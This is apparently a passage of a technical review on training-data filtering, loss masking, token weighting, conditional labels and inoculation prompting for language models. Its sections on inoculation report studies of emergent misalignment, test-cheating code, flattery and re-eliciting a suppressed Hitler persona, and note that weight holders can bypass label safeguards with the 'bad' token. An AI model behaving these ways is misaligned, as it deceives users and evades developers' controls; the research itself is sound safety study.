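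With both document and token filtering, models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered ones on the American questions and on the medical parts of MMLU. Scores are a poor way to compare two models that are both guessing, so these results may understate the difference between the filters. Token filtering had no visible effect on scores in other sciences and the humanities, but slightly lowered scores in biology.

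Open questions showed the difference between the filters more clearly. The researchers asked the models health questions that people often search for online, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. The token-filtered models gave correct answers 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model, and relevant or coherent answers three to four times less often. Document filtering reduced these rates less.

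When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model named the wrong bacteria but correctly linked the illness to food. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about low temperatures. On general instructions unrelated to medicine, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

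The botulism answer was wrong, but fluent and confident. Filtering alone does not make a model decline questions it can't answer, so a developer would have to train it to do so separately.

### Whether the trend will continue

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the largest had 1.8 billion parameters, which is very small for a language model. Rathi and Radford worry that the trend could reverse, which they call U-shaped scaling. A much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few documents that it finds with a search tool while answering. Rathi and Radford want tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

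Larger models also train on more text, so the same filter lets more unwanted tokens through. Suppose one token in a thousand is unwanted and the filter catches 99% of those. A model trained on 36 billion tokens, about the right amount for 1.8 billion parameters, would still learn from 360,000 unwanted ones. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would learn from 150 million. The share is the same, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to teach a model a pattern, about 250, hardly depended on the size of the corpus. Their pattern was simple and had a distinctive trigger, though. Practical knowledge of weapons consists of many separate facts and skills, which 250 stray documents seem less likely to supply.

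*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. It also lists as open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter correctly passes as harmless. If they can, improving the filter's recall would not prevent them.

Rathi and Radford think filtering would be useful even if the trend reversed. A model that lacks the knowledge has to work it out at length before answering, and this written reasoning gives a monitoring system more chances to detect what the user is trying to do.

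### When the unwanted thing is the exact wording

Memorised text poses a different problem, because no single word in it is objectionable. The developer wants the model to learn from the passage without reciting it. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed masking the loss on one in every k tokens, regardless of meaning. The model is not trained to predict the masked tokens in that passage. When it generates text, it must predict them from its general knowledge of language, and a wrong prediction usually makes the output diverge from the original.

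Small chances of error add up quickly over a long passage. Suppose the model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 and each masked one 0.95. The probability of reproducing 256 tokens exactly is then

ordinary training: 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 77%

one token in three masked: 0.999¹⁷¹ × 0.95⁸⁵ ≈ 1.1%

Over 16 tokens the figures are 98% and 75%, so the method does little to stop a model from repeating a short phrase.

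The mask has to fall on the same tokens every time the passage appears. With a fresh random mask on a quarter of the tokens, a passage repeated 50 times would still give the model about 37 chances to learn each token, and it would eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function to turn the preceding 13 tokens into a number between 0 and 1, and mask the next token if the number is below 1/k. Copies of a news article on different websites then get the same mask, even if the headers and advertisements differ. A shorter context would make the model worse at common phrases. If the hash used only the preceding seven words, the model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power".

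In an extreme test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with a quarter of the tokens masked. They also trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. When a third or a quarter of the tokens were masked, the models' continuations of these passages were mostly no closer to the original than those of a model that had never seen them. With a quarter masked, the continuations first departed from the original at a masked token 81% of the time, which supports the proposed explanation.

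Scores on standard tests hardly changed, but the model learns from fewer tokens in each text. With a quarter of the tokens masked, it had to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion, about a third more.

The goldfish loss is much better at keeping a model from reproducing a text than at concealing that the model trained on it. An attacker who already has a passage can check whether the model predicts it unusually well. The better of two such attacks identified well over 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand others. The models also retained information from the passages. Adding the Wikipedia text raised the goldfish models' scores on one test of yes-or-no questions as much as it raised the ordinary model's. The method is therefore suitable for copyright problems but useless against dangerous knowledge, which a model can express in different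 words.

### Goldfish loss in larger models

Hans and colleagues left open whether the method would work for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, which memorise more. *Democratizing AI* (2025) partly answers this with tests in which models with 70 and 405 billion parameters trained further on text with half the tokens masked. Exact recall fell to about the level for text outside that extra training. It still rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because that model had already memorised the masked tokens when it first trained on Wikipedia, and masking can't remove what a model has already learned.

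Much lighter masking also seems to be enough. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that trained with 2% of tokens masked. The researchers prompted each model with 50 tokens from a book it had trained on up to 128 times, then compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages after ordinary training. The models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. At this rate, about ten of every 500 tokens are masked, and a model that guessed each of them correctly half the time would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Masking 2% of tokens adds about 2% to the text needed for training, and the models trained this way scored as well as ordinarily trained ones on other tests, or better.

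Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, have since used a variant of the method to train open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They report that it strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages the models had seen 128 times.

Near-duplicates remain a weakness, as Hans and colleagues warned. Changing one word in a passage changes the mask on the tokens that follow, so a model trained on several versions can learn from one version the tokens that are masked in another. The risk is presumably greatest for famous texts that circulate in many editions.

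### Weighting tokens by TF-IDF

Masking removes some tokens from the loss entirely. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, keep every token but weight it by TF-IDF, a measure that search engines have long used to find the words most characteristic of a document. Before rescaling so that the average is 1, the weight of a token is

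weight = tf × [ log( (1 + N) / (1 + df) ) + 1 ]

where tf is the number of times the token occurs in its own sequence, N is the number of recent sequences the software keeps track of, and df is how many of those contain the token. The researchers intend this to emphasise distinctive words and play down common ones such as "the", which they see as encouraging a model to memorise surface wording.

The formula does not quite do that. Suppose that N is 128 and that the naval page forms one sequence.

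| Token | Times in the sequence | Sequences containing it | Weight before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "quinine", a recurring topic | 3 | 1 | 15.5 |
| "the" | 12 | 128 | 12.0 |
| "quinine", mentioned once | 1 | 1 | 5.2 |
| "June" | 1 | 20 | 2.8 |

Because the formula multiplies by the number of occurrences, "the" gets more than twice the weight of a rare word that appears once. Tokens that occur only once in a passage and are not especially rare get the least weight. A model needs such tokens to recite a text, so the reason the method works may be closer to that of the goldfish loss than to the one its inventors give.

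They tested it by fine-tuning five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 sequences, to which they had added 100 Wikipedia passages repeated ten times each. They measured the longest run of tokens that a model's continuation shared with the original passage. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, TF-IDF weighting shortened this run by 14% on average. But the models had memorised very little to begin with. For the largest model, the average run fell from 3.9 tokens to 3.2.

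The effect was larger when the researchers trained all the parameters of the smallest model, TinyLlama. The average run fell from 8.3 tokens to 3.5, and the longest from 128 to 18. This test is more relevant because the model trained with the ordinary loss recited at least one passage in full. However, it covers only one model and doesn't include a comparison with the goldfish loss.

The weighting added less than 3% to training time. Predictions on unseen Wikipedia text improved in five of six tests, and the quality of news summaries barely changed. Li and colleagues describe the effect on question answering as within noise, but the share of exactly correct answers fell by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points in all six tests, which looks more like a small real decline. They did not train a model from scratch, and they caution that giving little weight to function words could make a new model learn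 grammar more slowly.

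## Training on everything and shaping the model by other means

Every method so far, from dropping documents to masking tokens, depends on somebody's judgement about what a model should learn. Some researchers think developers would do better to train on everything and control the model's behaviour in other ways. One of their objections is that filtering wastes data. DCLM-Baseline reduces 240 trillion tokens of web text to about 3.8 trillion, which Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, point out is too little to train a trillion-parameter model efficiently, even with some repetition. Korbak and colleagues argue that removing text also makes the data less varied, which can leave a model less robust and more biased, much as OpenAI's image filters did.

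A filter also only estimates which text is useful. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that aggressive filtering of web text made a GPT-like model worse at a wide range of tasks. The paper suggests that a classifier's score becomes a less reliable measure of usefulness when a developer selects very hard for it.

The case for filtering may also weaken as computing power grows. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, warn that heavily filtered datasets will become too small for future training budgets. Mohri and colleagues go further and argue that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. Their title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and they expect simpler methods that make better use of computation to outperform hand-designed filters.

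### Five filters against no filter

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the best model when computation is unlimited. They couldn't train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens and applied five existing filters to it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% | 338 million |
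| Repetition | Pages with few duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three rules above and some similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass a quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. They trained each one for many different durations, often repeating the same text, and measured its average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts. C4 and FineWeb-Edu are already filtered, so this measure should, if anything, favour filtering.

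Models trained on the unfiltered sample were the worst when computation was limited, but those with at least 330 million parameters became the best with enough of it. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text. The unfiltered sample overtook the filtered ones earlier for larger models. For the 15-million-parameter model, four of the five filters were still ahead after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the sample, and looked likely to stay ahead.

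DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 14 million tokens are very few for a large model. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and the unfiltered sample still did better once the model was large enough. Three question-answering tests showed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

### Adding deliberate junk

Mohri and colleagues then tried to damage the models by adding two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. For the second, they took additional web pages and shuffled the words within each page.

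Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the smallest model, but they hurt larger models less. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with shuffled pages than without them. This held for every amount tested except the largest, which was eight times the size of the original sample. In that case, the loss was still falling when training ended. Random strings mostly did not help, but large models trained with them came close to the loss they reached without them.

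A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn from it that "France" and "Paris" are related. But an empty context doesn't indicate whether the next page is shuffled, and the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document.

The researchers suggest that a large enough model handles good and bad text with separate components. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks whose inputs never overlap. The tasks do not interfere with one another if the model's rank, a measure of its capacity, is at least the number of tasks. With a lower rank they can interfere, and learning from bad data then makes the model worse at something useful.

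False statements that look like good text are a different problem, because the model has no way to separate them from true ones. In a second simplified model, the probability of an answer is the share of relevant documents that give it. If P is the share with the right answer before filtering, the filter lowers the loss on that answer by

−log [ P + (1 − P) × (share of wrong documents kept / share of right documents kept) ]

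The researchers had a language model check web pages against exam questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. At 12 to 1, P is 0.92, and even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.08. A strict filter that kept 1% of the right documents and 2% of the wrong ones would raise the loss by 0.07. The check was small and used subjects with rare keywords, so it is weak evidence about topics on which false claims are common.

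### How much computation it would take

A larger sample of unfiltered text needs more training before its advantage appears. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered sample overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. A sample 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models need fewer passes.

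Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens, first assuming four passes over the data and then assuming 600 training tokens per parameter. They estimated a crossing point near 10³⁰ operations in both cases. The largest training run in their comparison used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a two-thousandth of the number at the crossing point. They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

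The model would also have to be enormous. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 10³⁰ operations and four passes imply about 170 trillion parameters. Training on 600 tokens per parameter would instead imply about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes. The largest sample in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the full dataset, so 10³⁰ is a rough guess. Until that much computation is available, the study's own results support filtering, and Beam's developers were probably right to filter less strictly as their models grew rather than stop filtering altogether.

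The result also applies only to pretraining. In fine-tuning, there is some evidence that fewer, higher-quality examples work slightly better. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, compares a strict selection of 1.145 million examples with a looser one of 1.833 million. Training on the strict selection gave an average score of 68.83 on six tests, compared with 67.98 for the looser one, but worse results on mathematics.

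### A low loss does not mean good behaviour

Mohri and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. They did not test whether their models produced abusive text or contained dangerous knowledge. A model can have low loss and still do either. In the example of the prompt with a 91% chance of an unwanted continuation, the model had the lowest possible loss.

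If a large model can learn from pages with all their words shuffled, it can probably learn from the fragments that a filter for dangerous knowledge leaves behind, so filtering may not keep it ignorant. A developer who trains on everything therefore needs another way to control how the model uses what it learns.

### Labelling text as good or bad

In conditional training, Korbak and colleagues keep the unwanted text and label it. They split every document into sentences, or lines in the case of computer code, and score each one automatically, for example with a toxicity classifier. They put a special "good" token before each segment that scores well enough and a "bad" token before the others. The model trains on all of it with the ordinary loss, so every training weight remains 1. To generate text, the developer starts the model with the "good" token and sets the probability of the "bad" token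 to zero.

In theory, labelling gives the same output as filtering. If each document has one label, the documents labelled "good" are exactly those that a filter with the same classifier would keep, so an ideal model started with "good" writes what an ideal model trained on the filtered data would write. The classifier's mistakes also have the same effect, so the example prompt has the same 34% chance of an unwanted continuation after labelling as after filtering. Any advantage of labelling has to come from what a real, imperfect model learns from the text that a filter would remove.

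Korbak and colleagues tested this with models of 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three goals, tested separately, were to avoid toxic language, avoid personal information, and write Python code that follows the language's style guide. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The method matched or slightly exceeded plain training on two tests of language understanding.

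Filtering reduced unwanted output nearly as well as labelling, and did better for code style. But for personal information and code style, it moved the model's output further from that of GPT-3, a much stronger model, than any other method did, which the researchers took as a sign of lost ability. On a programming test, however, the filtered model did better than the one trained with labels.

Two methods that used the same scores as training weights barely reduced unwanted output and still made the models less capable. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every token in a bad segment, worked well against toxicity but poorly against personal information.

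Labelling worked best when it began at the start of training. For personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half. The researchers also had another language model search for prompts that would bring out unwanted text. The model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds of this search to reach the scores that a model with labels only in fine-tuning reached after one. But the scores rose with every round and had not levelled off when the search ended.

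### Later kinds of label

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on text in which they had marked harmful passages with a warning tag. They inserted the tag at random places in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. When the model generates an answer, a search procedure checks how likely each of several possible continuations is to lead to the tag, and drops the half most likely to do so.

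Further training on harmless school mathematics often weakens a model's safeguards, so the researchers measured how often the model complied with harmful requests afterwards. The rate was 38.8% for a model trained on raw web text. It fell to 20.0% when they added rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals and moral lessons, and to about 8% when they also added the tags. With tags only in fine-tuning, it was about 30%. As in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, tags worked much better when the model had them from early on.

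Labels can also indicate quality. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents on criteria such as expertise and accuracy, then put one of five labels, from low to high, at the start of each document. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with labels on the mathematics and code. This raised its average score on standard tests from 43.1 to 48.7, and its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 35.8 to 50.2. When they trained an existing model further, labels cut the computation needed by a factor of up to 2.8, including the computation used for the ratings. The model did better than one trained without labels only when its prompt included a label, so the gain came from being able to ask for good text. In fine-tuning, where the examples were already well chosen, the gain was only about one point.

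Some labels take almost no work to produce. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's web address in front of its text and leaving the addresses out at the end of training, so that the model also works without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster, and including a suitable address in the prompt reduced harmful output.

But a model can come to rely on its labels. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with such labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up with longer prompts. Models trained with labels presumably get less practice at this inference, because the label already identifies the kind of text.

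### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea in fine-tuning, where the example answers may teach an unwanted trait along with a useful one. In the training prompts, the developer tells the model to show the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. Two groups had this idea independently in 2025 and agreed on the name.

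In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals.

They then studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this wider effect on three datasets, though the model still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code.

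According to the researchers, the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. This explanation fits how fine-tuning ordinarily works, since the training push is weaker on tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.1 to 0.9, the push towards that word falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

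Several tests support this explanation. A similar-sounding instruction that did not mention errors in the code failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In another test, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction. The effect was weaker in a matching test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

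In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on four other problems: code that passes the given test without solving the task, flattery, toxic replies, and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four, usually without much loss of the useful skill. Even when every example solution cheated on the test, the model wrote correct code more often than before fine-tuning with two of the four instructions they tried.

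Instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. One model never cheated when asked to, but the method still worked on it. The researchers think this model did not yet follow instructions. It may have learned during fine-tuning to connect the instruction with cheating, in which case the instruction worked as a "bad" label.

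### Where inoculation goes wrong

The developer has to know what the unwanted trait is and find wording that works, which can be hard. In the flattery test, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing "behave" to "respond" made it much less effective. Longer training also seemed to weaken the protection in two of the four problems. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to bring out harmful traits because the model refuses, although asking it to play a villainous adviser worked better.

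The instruction can also suppress useful traits. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn capitals less well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that using the instruction on only some of the examples, with a neutral prompt on the rest, on average kept more of the wanted trait and let through less of the unwanted one. In one test with poetic style, however, more of the unwanted trait came through.

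### Calling the pattern back up

With all these methods, the model still learns the unwanted pattern, and the right prompt may bring it back. A company that runs the model itself can remove special tokens, such as Korbak and colleagues' labels, from anything a user types. But people who download a model can start a prompt with the "bad" label, or switch off the search that Maini and colleagues' tags depend on. Labels therefore offer little protection against someone who has the model's weights and wants dangerous knowledge.

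An inoculation instruction is ordinary language, so users might bring the trait back by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography without naming him. The inoculation was the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the training prompts. Without it, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of its answers when a question used the same unusual format as the training examples. With it, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. But putting the instruction back in the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the character back. With a differently worded inoculation, only prompts very close to it did so.

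Diluting bad examples with good ones has the same weakness. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. This again follows from Bayes' rule, because the template resembles the bad examples. After fine-tuning on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 good conversations reduced the rate with the template to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the template.

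Developers can reduce the problem by training a model on answers it wrote itself under the instruction. For GPT-4.1 trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, this cut misaligned answers from 21.6% to 11.6% when the exact instruction was given again, and to zero with similar or opposite instructions. It did not help Qwen3-32B. Dubiński and colleagues studied this method because Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own answers.

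The prompts that revive a trait can be partly predicted from the model's internal activity. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared this activity under different prompts and found that more of the trait returned when the activity was closer to that under the inoculation instruction. Similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording.

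One possible remedy is to replace the instruction with a new token that users cannot type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests this on emergent misalignment. After ordinary inoculation, typing the English name of the trait produced misaligned answers 12–32% of the time, compared with at most 8% after inoculation with the private token. The private token failed on two other tasks, flattery and toxic replies. It also caused one model to lose part of the trait it was supposed to keep.

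A private token can also take on a meaning that ordinary words share. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation at an earlier stage of training and uses a token that stands for quarantine. On questions similar to the training data, the misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, and to 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. Telling the model that it was *not* in quarantine often triggered the bad behaviour too.

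## Whether weights still act on a model that can fit all its data

Labels and inoculation leave every training weight at 1. A developer could instead give unwanted material a low weight, but an older doubt is that weights may have no lasting effect on a large network. A model too small to get every training example right has to trade off errors between examples, and it makes most of its mistakes on those with low weights. If a network can get every example right, there is no such trade-off for the weights to influence.

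### Cats, dogs and fading weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on classifiers rather than generative models. They trained an image network on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes through the data. They used 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs, and repeated each from nine random starting points. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. By the end, the results for most weightings were indistinguishable from those without weighting.

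The trained models also tended to agree on individual test images. On average, 82% of the models trained with different weights gave an image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their starting point. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which reduces random variation, so it probably slightly understates the weights' influence.

Even an ideal classifier might ignore the weights in this test, because the correct label for a cat picture is "cat" at any weight. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the test with 5% of the labels in each class flipped. A typical cat picture then has a 5% chance of the label "dog", and if dogs have 256 times the weight of cats, the ideal classifier should call it a dog. The weights still made little difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

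They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognise paraphrases. But the models with the most extreme weights needed more than 100 passes over the data to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore end before the weights stop affecting the model.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A more modern network kept some of the effect after 1,000 passes only if it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Byrd and Lipton did not consider the penalty a satisfactory remedy. With the penalty, a weight's effect depends on the penalty's strength, which a developer cannot determine from the target distribution.

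Removing pictures did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton deleted some of the cat or dog pictures, the network predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the shift.

### Why the weights fade

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. An example's margin measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. Once every training example is on the correct side, the network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its parameters, which makes all its predictions more confident without moving the boundary. The loss on an example is then roughly

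loss ≈ weight × exp(−scale × margin)

Suppose one example has a margin of 1 and a weight of 1, and another has a margin of 1.2 and a weight of 256. At a scale of 10, the second example contributes 35 times as much loss as the first. At a scale of 100, the first contributes about 1.9 million times as much as the second. The weight stays fixed as the scale grows, but the effect of the margin grows exponentially, so eventually only the examples with the smallest margins matter.

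For a linear classifier, the boundary therefore moves towards the position that maximises the smallest margin, and the weights change only how quickly it gets there. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks trained with a very weak penalty on their parameters. This also explains why stopping early or penalising large parameters works as a remedy and dropout does not, since only the first two keep the scale from growing.

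Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that a weight of 3 is the same as three copies of an example, and that extra copies do not move a boundary that depends only on where the examples lie. They attribute this to the exponential in the ordinary loss rather than the size of the network. With a loss that falls as a power of the margin, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% better than with the weighted ordinary loss. Language models use the ordinary loss, so they share this part of the problem.

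### Fitting the examples and fitting the distribution

They usually lack the other condition, a training set that the model fits perfectly. After "She put the cup on the", some texts continue with "table" and others with "shelf". No model can give both words a probability close to 1, so the loss cannot approach zero. Xu and colleagues prove that the weights do determine the solution when a linear classifier cannot separate the data.

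This argument has a gap, because nearly every long passage in a corpus occurs only once. A large enough network could memorise each passage's single continuation, as Byrd and Lipton's network fitted the wrong labels. The small number of training passes mostly prevents this. A model that sees each text once has to predict it before training on it. By contrast, the Llama 2 model that memorised most of its Wikipedia articles had gone through them 100 times.

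Developers increasingly repeat their data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in a second pass is worth 87–102% as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes in short training runs and about ten in long ones. With a billion different tokens available, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. They measured how well models predicted unseen text, not the effect of weights, but their results give developers a reason to stop long before the effect of weights faded in BERT.

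The doubt is more serious when text is scarce. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes how repeated training on a small amount of specialist text helps up to a point, after which the model overfits some tokens more than others. Weights would presumably lose their effect first on the tokens the model had memorised.

### The ideal weighted model

A model can therefore match the distribution of its data perfectly without having memorised the examples. What weights do to such a model follows from the loss. Let p(x | context) be the share of cases in which x follows a given context in the data, and let q(x | context) be the model's probability for it. The weighted loss in that context is

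−Σₓ w(context, x) × p(x | context) × log q(x | context)

Dividing this by the sum of all the products w × p does not change which model is best. It turns the products into probabilities that add up to 1, so the expression becomes an ordinary average loss on data with those probabilities. An ordinary loss is lowest when the model matches its data, so

q(x | context) = w(context, x) × p(x | context) / Σᵧ w(context, y) × p(y | context)

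If an unwanted continuation follows a context 30% of the time and has a weight of 0.1, while all others have a weight of 1, the ideal model produces it with probability 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. This holds for any model that can represent the result, regardless of size, and more training only brings the model closer to it. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves this rule for token weights taken from a frozen model, and *Fenchel Tilting* (2026) uses the same rule for diffusion models.

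This works only if the weights stay fixed. In Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the weights depend on the model's probabilities, so each update changes the target for the next one. Hu and colleagues show how quickly this can suppress less common continuations. If each update reached its target, a continuation that makes up 60% of the data and starts with a probability of 50% would reach 98% after ten updates.

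### When the weight cancels

A weight that depends only on the context multiplies every term in the formula's numerator and denominator, so it cancels. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) makes the same point about a related training objective, in which such weights change how much each context contributes but not what the model should predict in that context.

This limits what a low weight on whole documents can achieve. If a developer gives every post from an abusive forum a weight of 0.1, the ideal model starts such a post a tenth as often when it writes without a prompt. But if a prompt contains half a post that could only have come from that forum, every continuation has the same weight, and the model finishes the post as it would have without weighting. Weighting individual tokens avoids this if the weights differ between abusive and harmless continuations.

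Weights on contexts still matter for a model that falls short of the ideal. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that when a model can represent the true rule and only the mix of inputs changes, training without weights is already the best method for a large set of problems. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that real models often cannot represent the true rule, and then the weights help determine where the errors fall. Limited training has a similar effect. A mathematical text is usually easy to recognise from its first lines, so a weight on mathematics depends almost entirely on the context. Doubling that weight still clearly helped in the experiment with separate loss weights for mathematics and general knowledge, so that model was evidently far from its ideal.

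### Low weights, filters and zero

The table applies the formula to the 30% example and to the prompt that led to an unwanted continuation 91% of the time when 1% of the corpus was unwanted.

| Weight on the unwanted material | 30% example | One-percent corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Only a weight of zero removes the pattern from the ideal model. Any weight above zero just divides the odds by a fixed number, and a longer prompt can multiply them again. For example, four more tokens, each twice as likely in the unwanted part of the corpus as elsewhere, raise the odds sixteenfold and the probability from 50% back up to 94%.

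A filter that misses some documents has the same weakness. If it catches 90% of the unwanted documents at random and removes nothing else, the remaining tenth has the same total weight on average as the full set with a weight of 0.1. The ideal model is therefore the same. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, likewise interpret token weights as a way of choosing data, with weights between 0 and 1 corresponding to sampling a token less often. When a filter also removes some good documents, the equivalent weight is

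(1 − recall) / (1 − share of good documents removed)

For a filter with 95% recall that removes 2% of the good documents, this is 0.05/0.98, or 0.051. Multiplying the odds of 10.1 to 1 in the one-percent example by 0.051 gives odds of about 0.52 to 1, which is the 34% chance of an unwanted continuation found earlier.

Filtering out documents and giving them low weights can have different effects in practice. Filters are more likely to miss unusual documents. If a fact appears in only one document, filtering out that document removes the fact completely, whereas a low weight leaves a faint trace of it. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) also reports that changing how often examples appear works better than changing their weights, even though the two are statistically equivalent, because networks learn from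 small random batches. Along with Byrd and Lipton's result on deleted pictures, this favours filtering over low weights when a developer can choose either.

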